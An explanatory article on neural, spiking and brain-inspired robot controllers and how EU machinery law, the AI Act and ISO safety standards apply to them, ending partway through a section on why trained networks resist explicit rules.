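# Can neural and brain-inspired robot controllers be governed by explicit rules?

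## What is a brain-inspired robot controller, and what would it mean to govern one by rules?

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote this program by hand. Many robots now use neural networks instead, which are large sets of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the robot performs its task. A smaller group uses brain-inspired controllers. These are neural networks that copy features of nervous systems, such as neurons that communicate in brief pulses, circuits that generate a rhythm, or connections that keep changing while the robot works.

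Legislators and standards bodies write their requirements for robots as explicit rules about distances, speeds, stops, consent and the deletion of data. An explicit rule is written separately from the controller, in words or in logic, and someone can check the robot's behavior against it. How well such a rule fits a neural controller depends partly on how the controller works and partly on what "govern" means, since people use the word for at least three different arrangements.

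### The control loop

Every controller runs a loop in which it reads the sensors, computes a command, and sends it to the motors. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (El Filali, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-gram butterfly-like robot whose controller runs this loop 100 times a second. An inertial sensor measures rotation and acceleration. The controller uses these measurements to estimate the robot's tilt and heading, compares these estimates with the commanded angles, and shifts the stroke of the two wings to reduce the difference.

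The robot first flew with a hand-written controller of a very common type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law:

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here e is the error (the commanded angle minus the measured one) and u is the correction. The proportional term responds to the present error, the second term to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. For pitch, their gains were 0.6, 0.55 and 0.05. An engineer can use these gains to predict how the controller will behave. For example, a pitch error of 10 degrees contributes a correction of 6 through the proportional term, and doubling the error doubles that contribution.

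El Filali and colleagues then replaced this law, and the filter that estimated the robot's attitude, with two neural networks trained to imitate them. The networks take up about 256 kibibytes of memory, or about 65,000 values at four bytes each. The robot still flies, but none of these values has a meaning of its own the way a gain of 0.6 does. To find out what the controller does at an error of 10 degrees, one has to run it, and the answer also depends on what the network's neurons were doing just before.

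### Conventional networks

In a conventional neural network (ANN), each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve. Sanyal, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Neuromorphic Navigation*, write this as

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

where the x are inputs, the w are weights and b is the constant. The plainest arrangement is feedforward, with numbers passing through a series of layers in one direction. Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained a network of this kind to steer Astrobee, a free-flying robot that NASA keeps on the International Space Station. Twelve numbers go in (linear and angular velocity, and the errors in position and orientation), two layers of 64 neurons process them, and six come out as force and torque. After training,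 the weights of such a network usually stay frozen.

Training takes one of two main forms. In reinforcement learning, which Stewart and colleagues used, the robot tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also limits how much a single update can change the policy. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert, which may be a person or an older controller.

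A well-known weakness of imitation is that a competent expert rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. To address this on a small quadrotor, Stroobants, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control*, let a partly trained network fly while they logged what the old controller would have done. They also added random disturbances to the old controller's own commands and recorded how it recovered. Neither imitation nor training by reward requires anyone to state how the robot should behave in general. The designer supplies examples or a reward, and training adjusts the network's weights to capture whatever regularities help to fit them.

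A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot actions. Developers commonly start with a network already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A user can type a rule into the instruction, but the network receives it as one more input alongside the images, which alone doesn't guarantee that the robot's actions will follow the rule.

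### Spiking networks and plasticity

A spiking neural network (SNN) replaces the continuous number that passes between neurons with a pulse. Each neuron builds up a potential over time, loses some of it at every step, and sends a spike when the potential crosses a threshold. This is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, use an update rule that, without its constant bias term, reads

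V(t+1) = β · V(t) + S(t+1)

V is the potential, β is a decay factor between 0 and 1, and S is the weighted input from other neurons. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to 0. With a decay factor of 0.8, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.4, the first five steps go as follows.

| Step | Carried over | Input | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |
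| 2 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.72 | no |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.4 | 0.976 | no |
| 4 | 0.781 | 0.4 | 1.181 | yes, then reset to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |

The neuron fires on every fourth step. With an input of 0.15 it would never fire, because the potential levels off at 0.15 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.75. With an input of 0.41 instead of 0.40, the potential reaches 1.0004 at step 3 and the neuron fires a step earlier. A small change in input may therefore shift a whole spike or have no effect on the output. The reset after a spike varies between designs. Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, subtract the threshold instead of resetting the potential to zero, which would leave 0.181 at step 4 in the table.

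Motors need continuous commands, so the flapping-wing controller computes them as a weighted sum of the spikes in its last layer. Spiking networks are appealing because a neuron that doesn't spike sends nothing, so the hardware can skip that work. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 take advantage of this by running spiking networks directly, with memory and computation in the same place.

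Spikes make training harder. The standard method adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, and an all-or-nothing spike has no useful slope. Engineers therefore use a surrogate gradient, a smooth curve that stands in for the spike only when computing weight corrections during training, so the neurons still either fire or stay silent in flight. Stroobants and colleagues used 1 / (1 + (7x)²), where x is the distance of the potential from the threshold.

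Some brain-inspired controllers also have plasticity: their connection strengths change during use. The best-known mechanism is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If neuron A fires just before neuron B, the connection from A to B strengthens; if A fires just after B, it weakens. The longer the gap, the smaller the change. The rule is local because it uses only the timing of the two neurons that the connection joins. In a reward-modulated version, a signal of success or failure scales or reverses the change. Researchers have used such rules for tasks such as letting robot arms adapt to changing friction, though in the survey by Huebotter and colleagues these controllers are still limited to fairly simple tasks. The three flight controllers described below are spiking but keep the weights they learned in training, so the worry that a robot's behaviour will drift after delivery applies to plastic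 controllers, not to all spiking ones.

### Rhythm generators and liquid networks

Animals walk, swim and fly with the help of central pattern generators, neural circuits that produce a rhythm without needing a command for each beat. Roboticists copy the idea with varying fidelity. In the flapping-wing robot the pattern generator is simply a sine wave,

ζ(t) = A · sin(2πft + φ) + o(t)

with ζ the wing angle, A the amplitude, f the frequency, φ the phase and o(t) an offset that the spiking network supplies. The same offset on both wings pitches the robot; opposite offsets turn it. El Filali and colleagues also tried doing without the sine wave and training a network to produce the servo commands outright. That network copied the expert well near the training frequency of 3.25 wingbeats a second and became irregular at other frequencies. With the oscillator in place, the network had only the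 corrections to learn, and the basic stroke stayed regular.

Nourse and Quinn built a rhythm generator out of spiking neurons. The neurons form a ring in which one is active at a time and suppresses the others, while helper neurons move the activity to the next position. The position of the active neuron represents an angle, and a designer can set the direction, speed and radius of the resulting motion separately. Nourse and Quinn wanted a circuit whose parts have known functions because they regard spiking networks trained end to end as black boxes that raise questions of safety and stability.

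Liquid networks are another continuous-time design. Each neuron follows a differential equation, and its response speed depends on its current input. The neurons pass continuous values instead of spikes, but like spiking networks, liquid networks carry an internal state, so the same sensor reading can produce different commands depending on earlier readings.

### What these controllers do on real robots

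The flapping-wing robot runs its spiking networks on a microcontroller that costs about five dollars. The networks were trained on roughly 10 minutes of real flight data and 150 minutes of synthetic data. In untethered indoor flight, the robot followed pitch and yaw commands with typical errors of 6.3 and 8.9 degrees respectively. One pass through the spiking networks took 680 microseconds, compared with 1,059 for a conventional network with a matching layout, and used 18 per cent less power. This comparison favours the spiking networks because the conventional network was unoptimised. When El Filali and colleagues rewrote both to use the chip's vector instructions, the spiking networks took 558 microseconds and the conventional network 649, a gap of 14 per cent.

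Stroobants and colleagues flew a 35-gram quadrotor with a spiking network that issues torque commands 500 times a second. The network tracked commanded roll angles with an error of 3.03 degrees, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary PID controller, and its performance varied more between flights. Early versions oscillated. The spiking neurons' internal memory made the network lag the controller it was copying by five or six time steps, so the researchers trained it to predict that controller's output about six steps ahead.

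This network also ran on an ordinary microcontroller, because the available neuromorphic boards were too large for such a small drone or too hard to obtain. It needed around 7,500 additions per update, while the conventional pipeline needs the equivalent of about 3,000. Stroobants and colleagues expect the energy saving to come from running vision and control together on a single neuromorphic chip, and don't expect spikes to save much on attitude control alone.

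Stewart and colleagues tested their Astrobee controller on a physical Loihi 2 chip, but with a simulated robot. They first converted their conventional network into a form in which a neuron transmits only when its value has changed by more than a set amount. Each decision used 0.013 joules on the chip, compared with 0.217 on a graphics processor. The simulator required a workstation graphics card, so the ratio is a poor guide to how the chip would compare with the kind of low-power computer a robot would carry. A similar policy had already run on an ordinary processor aboard the space station.

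The conversion also made the robot less accurate. The average final position error rose from 2 centimetres to 20 in a half-metre undocking manoeuvre, and from 6 centimetres to 40 on randomly chosen manoeuvres. Stewart and colleagues put this down to small errors that build up from the spike encoding and from rounding to whole numbers. Of the three results, this one matters most for a distance rule. Moving the same trained policy to different hardware added more than 30 centimetres to the average error on the random manoeuvres, so a safety test of the original controller would not have covered the converted one.

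Neuromorphic chips have also controlled physical robots. Stewart and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network on the first Loihi chip generated the torques for a real arm that opened a cabinet door and a drawer. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) later ran several networks together on Loihi 2, coordinated by a spiking state machine. In simulation, an equivalent network used a robot arm to insert a plug.

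Still, most learned robots in use today run on conventional networks. Huebotter and colleagues say the same of continuous control in general. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a review of drones under 50 grams, class neuromorphic control as an emerging method even for these drones, where low power use should matter most. Rules written for learned robots now would therefore apply mainly to frozen conventional networks, with spiking and plastic networks as a smaller and less tested group.

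### Three meanings of "governed by rules"

In a 2026 interview for Michigan Tech's *Research into Neuromorphic Robots*, the engineer Hongyu An said that explainable controllers would make it possible to "hardcode moral guardrails", then described doing so by monitoring the robot's behaviour, auditing its decisions and stepping in if it starts to learn something unsafe. Hardcoding, monitoring and auditing are different methods, and each can fail while the others still work.

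A rule can be built into the network, so that the network's own structure or weights keep its output within bounds. For example, the last step of the robot-arm controller that Huebotter and colleagues trained is a mathematical function whose values always lie between −1 and 1, so no set of weights or sensor reading can produce a larger command. But no limit on the output alone can determine whether a command would bring the arm too close to someone's head, because that depends on where the head is.

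A rule can also be enforced outside the network. A separate component, usually called a safety layer, receives each proposed action before it reaches the motors and changes or blocks it if it would break the rule. This can work even if the network is opaque, provided the layer has the right information and acts in time, which on the quadrotor would mean within two milliseconds.

A rule can instead bind people. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, argue that this is the only sensible reading. Their five principles, drafted in 2010, address those who design, sell and use robots. They reject Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics partly because such laws do not work in practice, since a robot could not know every way in which a person might come to harm, but mainly because they treat the robot as the subject of the law. On their view, a robot is a tool and is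 never legally responsible. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, likewise hold that regulation targets the people who design, build or work with robots, at least until robots acquire a legal capacity to act.

This account of legal responsibility is hard to fault, and the safety and privacy laws that now apply to robots do place their duties on people and companies. But it doesn't explain how a manufacturer with a duty to keep a robot from striking people can build one that avoids doing so. Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, therefore distinguish regulation of human behaviour from regulation of robot behaviour, and propose "regulation by design" as a way to make robot behaviour comply with legal norms. In practice, the maker meets this duty by putting a rule inside the controller or around it.

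The maker of a robot controlled by a trained network is still answerable for it, but can no longer show compliance by pointing to a line of code. Leenes and colleagues say a robot differs from an ordinary object because someone can program its behaviour, and they see only a difference of complexity between a traffic light and a driverless car. That is a fair description of a robot controlled by a PID law. In a trained network, the programmer's instructions specify only how to multiply and add, and the behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote.

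### Thresholds and judgement

Rules also differ in how much judgement it takes to apply them. A program can check "Keep 0.5 metres away from people" on every pass through the control loop by measuring the distance and comparing it with 0.5. "Process only the personal data that is necessary" gives no threshold, so someone has to decide what the data is necessary for and whether a blurred image or no image would have worked as well.

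American lawyers draw a similar line between rules and standards. *How to Do Things with Standards* gives a speed limit as an example of a rule and a duty to take reasonable care as an example of a standard. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's content is set afterwards, when a court or an official applies it to the case. Kaplow was writing about people, but the timing matters even more for a machine that issues a command every few milliseconds, because it can use only what somebody has settled in advance.

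The threshold of 0.5 metres is exact, but the term "people" is not, and the robot may rely on another neural network to detect them in a camera image. Threshold rules also cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should, a problem Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. A strict half-metre rule would stop a care robot from handing a patient a glass of water, but would allow a heavy arm to swing at full speed 60 centimetres from someone's face.

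The research project COHUBICOL sees a more fundamental obstacle to converting judgement rules into code: legal norms cannot be applied without interpretation, which is what allows people to contest them. On that view, "legal by design", meaning law translated into software so that compliance is automatic, is a contradiction in terms. In *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, Koops and Leenes (2014) argued against the "privacy by design" provision in the draft of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which embraced the principle without detailing how to apply it.

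People can still convert part of a judgement rule into thresholds. Boden and colleagues describe a robot that monitors a vulnerable person around the clock and sends its recordings to a hospital. The medical benefit has to be weighed against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. Boden and colleagues suggest off-switches and limits on how long the data is kept. A robot can delete a recording after 30 days or stop recording when someone presses a button, but someone must first decide whether 30 days is too long for this patient and whether the camera belongs in the bedroom at all.

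## What do safety laws and standards require of a robot that learns?

In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that quoted Asimov's laws and largely agreed with Boden and colleagues about who must obey them. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the Parliament addressed the laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". Mahler thinks the Parliament was probably right to address these people but is less sure of its reason, because it remains to be seen what engineers can encode.

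The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation but created no duties. It also questioned whether a robot with growing autonomy is still a mere tool, a doubt that Boden and colleagues did not share. According to Mahler, the Commission responded piecemeal. The two relevant parts of its response are the AI Act, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and a new law on the safety of machines.

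### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has no separate category for robots. It covers any assembly of linked parts that has a drive system and at least one moving part and serves a specific application, a definition that fits nearly every robot. Its long list of exclusions includes weapons, most road vehicles, many household appliances, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. Most of the spiking robots described above are research machines and would probably fall under that last exclusion.

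The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which can be a company that builds a robot for its own warehouse. A customer who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot can also count as a manufacturer. Suppose a hospital retrains a delivery robot's controller so that the robot can open doors. The hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if the original maker had not planned for this change, the retraining creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and dealing with that risk requires certain kinds of new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Retraining that increases a risk but needs no such measure is not a substantial modification.

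The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, and machines lawfully placed on the market under it by then can stay on sale. The version of the Regulation printed in June 2023 gave the start date as 14 January, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) corrected it five days after publication.

Like much EU product law, the Regulation sets out what a machine must achieve and leaves the engineering to technical standards. Annex III lists the essential health and safety requirements. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has officially cited for this purpose), the machine is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark. Mahler calls this meta-regulation, because much of the law governs how companies assess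 and control their own risks. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it works poorly where the standards don't yet exist.

### What the controller must do

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, sets some requirements for every machine, whether or not it learns. A hardware fault or an error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone gives the stop command. The manufacturer must also enable a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, covering the five years after each upload.

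One of these general requirements applies directly to learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". In a controller with plasticity, every change in a connection strength is a change the machine makes to itself. The manufacturer must therefore either show that no such change can create a hazard or keep learning separate from the parts that keep the robot safe. The second option is much easier to defend, and it suggests a fixed safety layer around a changing controller.

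Three further duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.

The control system must not cause the machine to act outside "its defined task and movement space". The limit on movement space is a threshold rule, which a program can check against the robot's coordinates. The task is harder to define. A manufacturer can write down a welding robot's single task, but a robot with a vision-language-action model takes its tasks from whoever is speaking to it. Defining its task as "anything the user asks for" would set no limit, while a closed list would remove much of the reason for buying the robot. Mahler adds that users commonly decide where a robot works and what it does there, and keep changing their minds. He expects future standards to specify how the boundaries can change while still serving their purpose.

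The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and to keep that data for a year so that an authority can check conformity. The volume is manageable for a small neural network. One with the twelve inputs and six outputs of the Astrobee controller, running 100 times a second at four bytes per number, would produce about 620 megabytes a day. Camera images would take up far more space. But the Regulation doesn't define what counts as data on a decision-making process. For a conventional safety layer, the log could show that the measured distance was 0.43 metres, the limit was 0.5, and the layer stopped the arm. An inspector could replay a neural network's decision from a log of its inputs and outputs, but the log wouldn't contain a comparable record of why the network made it. If the recordings show people, storing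 them for a year must also comply with privacy law.

Finally, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. Mahler reads this as requiring some means of interrupting or correcting harmful actions, similar to the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. Stopping the robot or restoring an earlier set of weights would seem to meet this requirement, but a plan to retrain the network by next month would not, because the robot could keep acting unsafely in the meantime.

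Annex III also requires the risk assessment to include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. According to Mahler, autonomous mobile machines must either stay in a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, and must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop them, start them or move them to a safe position. In a hospital, a robot carrying supplies between the pharmacy and the laboratory could be kept in a specified zone, while one that travels through waiting rooms would need to detect people.

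All of these requirements are mandatory, but under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. How leniently authorities interpret that clause will matter a good deal for a controller whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

For most machines the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone. Annex I lists the exceptions. For products in its Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can still do the assessment alone if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

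Part A contains two entries on machine learning, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems embedded in a machine. Both apply to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". In its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises its members to assess only the embedded system, not the whole machine.

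The phrase in Part A sets two conditions, self-evolving behaviour and a safety function, and for many robots it is doubtful whether either holds.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Since most learned robots run on frozen networks, a great deal turns on a term that the Regulation never defines.

The certification company Intertek interprets self-evolving behaviour broadly. Its *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that the legal test is a system's capacity to adapt, so a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if training has taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. A longer version of the argument (Intertek, 2025) includes pre-trained neural networks and reinforcement learning "even if 'frozen' post-training", on the grounds that the evolution happened during training and is evident in operation. Intertek sells AI assessment services and would gain customers from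 this reading, which is a reason to check its argument against the legal text. The text gives the argument some support, but probably not enough.

The best evidence against it is in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which are not binding but help courts interpret the articles. Recital 55 of the Machinery Regulation limits third-party assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems and excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can't learn while in use. Recital 12 refers to machines that "can learn to perform new actions", and Annex III mentions a machine's learning phase and its intended evolution over its lifetime. These phrases describe changes to a machine after it is built.

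The wording of Part A supports the same reading. If training with machine learning were enough to make a system self-evolving, the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" would be redundant. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* accordingly treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. By contrast, the AI Act's definition covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that frozen networks are also included. The machinery text has no similar wording.

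Intertek's reading fits the law's purpose better. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. It may be incapable of learning, but it is a stretch to call it "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", as Recital 55 puts it, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. It falls between the two kinds of software that Recital 55 contrasts.

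On balance, the text favours the narrower reading, under which a network frozen before sale is not self-evolving. The word "self-evolving" refers to change, and opacity is only one of the legislators' reasons for concern about that change. But a manufacturer who relies on this reading and is wrong will have sold a machine without a compulsory assessment.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. The European Commission's expert group on machinery has appointed an editorial group to write a guide to the Regulation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's slides, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), record a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. The expert group approved four chapters on 5 November, on subjects such as vibration and seat belts, but the editors had still not fully agreed on the draft about AI, according to IBF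 Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November. Even when complete, the guide won't be binding, as the Commission confirmed in the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A court would make the final decision on what the Regulation requires.

Software updates make it harder to distinguish a frozen robot from a self-evolving one. A manufacturer might collect data from its robots, retrain the network at headquarters and send out new weights every month. Each version is frozen, but the robot on the factory floor behaves differently in June than it did in January. The Regulation treats this partly as a planned change, since recital 32 requires the risk assessment to address updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. The updates probably do not make the robot self-evolving, because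 the company changed it, although someone standing beside the robot faces much the same change in behaviour either way.

### A learned controller behind a conventional safety layer

The condition about safety functions is clearer. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Both machine-learning entries in Part A apply only to systems that perform a safety function, and recital 55 confirms this limit. A learned controller that performs no safety function is therefore exempt from compulsory third-party assessment, even if it keeps learning.

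A neural network might control a robot arm that sorts parcels, while a laser scanner monitors the floor and a conventional safety controller slows or stops the arm when someone comes near. The manufacturer relies on the network only for sorting, not for protection, so Part A doesn't apply to it. The scanner and the safety controller may fall under Part B if a supplier sells them as separate products, because Part B lists devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions.

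The network doesn't escape the rest of the law. The duties in Annex III on task and movement space and on correction apply to self-evolving control systems designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. The recording duty is narrower, since it covers the decisions of software-based safety systems. On the parcel robot it would reach the safety controller, if that runs on software, but not the sorting network. The manufacturer of a parcel robot that keeps learning must meet these duties, but can certify this without outside help. The position for four designs looks like this:

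| Design | Extra duties for self-evolving control systems | Compulsory assessment under Part A |
|---|---|---|
| Controller keeps learning, conventional safety layer | Yes | No |
| Controller frozen before sale, conventional safety layer | Disputed, probably no | No |
| Embedded person detector keeps learning and triggers the stop | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded person detector frozen before sale and triggers the stop | Disputed, probably no | Disputed, probably no |

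The case in the last row is troubling because a frozen network that decides whether a person is present clearly performs a safety function. If a supplier sells it separately, Part B covers it as a device for detecting people, and the supplier will need a notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant. At the April meeting, participants raised concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements on AI. But if the robot's manufacturer builds the same detector into its own machine, Part B doesn't cover it because it isn't a separate product, and on the narrower reading of "self-evolving", the entry for embedded systems doesn't cover it either.

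There is a reasonable case for concentrating outside scrutiny on safety functions, because assessors have limited time and should focus on the part that must not fail rather than on a network that decides which parcel to pick up next. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety separate from learning. Its weakness is that the manufacturer decides which functions count as safety functions. For example, a safety layer that stops the arm when someone enters a zone does not protect people outside the zone from a parcel the arm throws. If the manufacturer relies on the network having learned not to throw things, the network is performing a safety function, even if the technical file does not classify it as one.

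### What the 2026 amendment changed

Until July 2026, a robot with a machine-learning safety function was due to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Machinery was listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk duties would have applied directly.

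The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by the legislators. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, logging, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

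The case for the change is that it removes duplicate duties and gives engineers one list of requirements to design against. Mahler had pointed out the overlap two years earlier. Both laws required human oversight, in slightly different terms. Both also required records: the AI Act required records of events, kept for at least six months, and the Machinery Regulation required data on decision-making, kept for at least one year. A manufacturer could satisfy both laws but had to work out nearly the same obligation twice. The amendment also lets manufacturers use standards written for the AI Act until equivalent machinery standards exist.

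The objection is that it leaves a gap. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, but the AI requirements may not follow until August 2028. Until they do, a notified body will assess a self-evolving safety system without, for example, the AI Act's specific requirements on training data. The Commission still has to draft the new rules, and either the Parliament or the Council can block them.

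Part of this gap would have existed even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The AI Act's duties for such products were originally due to start in August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them by a year for products that stayed in that section. Moving machinery to Section B replaced duties already written into law with an instruction to write new ones. This makes the requirements less certain, though only temporarily if the Commission meets its deadline.

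Another worry is that the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, whereas the delegated acts will add "health and safety requirements". Mahler had considered the machinery law's narrower focus tolerable because the AI Act would cover a robot's more sensitive functions. That reasoning still holds for software that is high-risk because of its use, such as a migration-control program running on a robot, since the amendment leaves that route into the AI Act in place.

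The amendment also rewrote the AI Act's definition of "safety component", with the stated aim of narrowing it. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Under Recital 7, systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance don't count, so a network for sorting parcels has no safety function.

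Under the definition's alternative test, which the amendment did not change, a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written for the old definition, give the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The same reasoning applies to robot controllers. The network is built to move parcels, but a malfunction may make the arm hit somebody in the head. The failures listed in the draft include drift, late outputs and misclassification, which are all familiar problems in learned controllers.

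The alternative test depends on the design of the whole product. If a conventional safety layer reliably stops the arm before it can hurt anyone, a malfunction of the network may endanger nobody, and the network would then not be a safety component. Even if it is one, it counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if the product also requires third-party assessment, which for most robots depends on the Machinery Regulation's Annex I. A dangerous controller with no recognised safety function can therefore meet the AI Act's definition of a safety component and still not count as high-risk. This gap existed before the amendment, and the delegated acts won't close it, because they apply only to systems that the AI Act already classes as high-risk.

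The two laws also define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is sold separately and isn't needed for the machine to function, so a robot's main controller can't be one. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition applies when classifying a system under that Act.

### Industrial robots, humanoids and the problem of stopping

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the workplace and application built around it. The new edition includes guidance, previously published separately, on robots that share space with people. One method in this guidance is to keep the robot at a distance from people that depends on how fast both are moving. Another is to limit the force and pressure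 of any contact. Engineers can check both without knowing whether a PID controller or a neural network generated the motion, so the standard can be used for robots with learned controllers even though it was developed around conventional ones.

Standards and law can differ on how to protect people. At the April 2026 meeting of the European Commission's expert group, France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, conflicts with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow other solutions where physical guards are impractical, but France read the Regulation as requiring barriers. Fencing off a robot that is meant to work among people would defeat its purpose. The group agreed that the draft needed improvement and better alignment with the law.

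China is working on rules specifically for humanoid robots. It issued research guidelines in November 2026 and proposed a mandatory ethics standard in December. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, so if adopted, this one would bind manufacturers, unlike an ISO standard alone.

Robots that balance raise a problem that older safety rules had little reason to consider. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires a machine to cut the energy supply to the motors concerned after a normal stop. This is safe for an arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes on its joints, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped for. The Regulation allows a monitored stop with the power on where operation requires one. It also requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", but doesn't explain how a biped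 should do this.

ISO 25785-1, still a working draft in 2025, is meant to set requirements for legged or wheeled industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. To avoid falling when the power goes off, such a robot could crouch or sit first, but that movement also needs control. If the learned network that controls the robot's walking also lowers it to the ground, the network is carrying out a protective measure, and the manufacturer can no longer claim that safety rests entirely with a conventional layer. If the network also keeps learning after sale, Part A requires a notified body to assess it.

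## Why is it hard to make a trained network follow a written rule?

Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to stay at least half a metre away from people. If an engineer wrote the controller by hand, they can add one line of code that sets the speed to zero whenever the measured distance falls below 0.5 metres. Adding the same rule to a trained network presents four separate difficulties, and solving one does little to solve the others.

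### There is no line to edit

The network that Stewart and colleagues trained to steer the Astrobee robot is tiny by current standards, but it has 5,248 connection weights and 134 constants if every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. None of these numbers represents a distance limit or anything else a rule might mention, and nearly all of them are used to calculate every command. An engineer who changes a weight to slow the robot near an astronaut will therefore also change how it moves when nobody is there.

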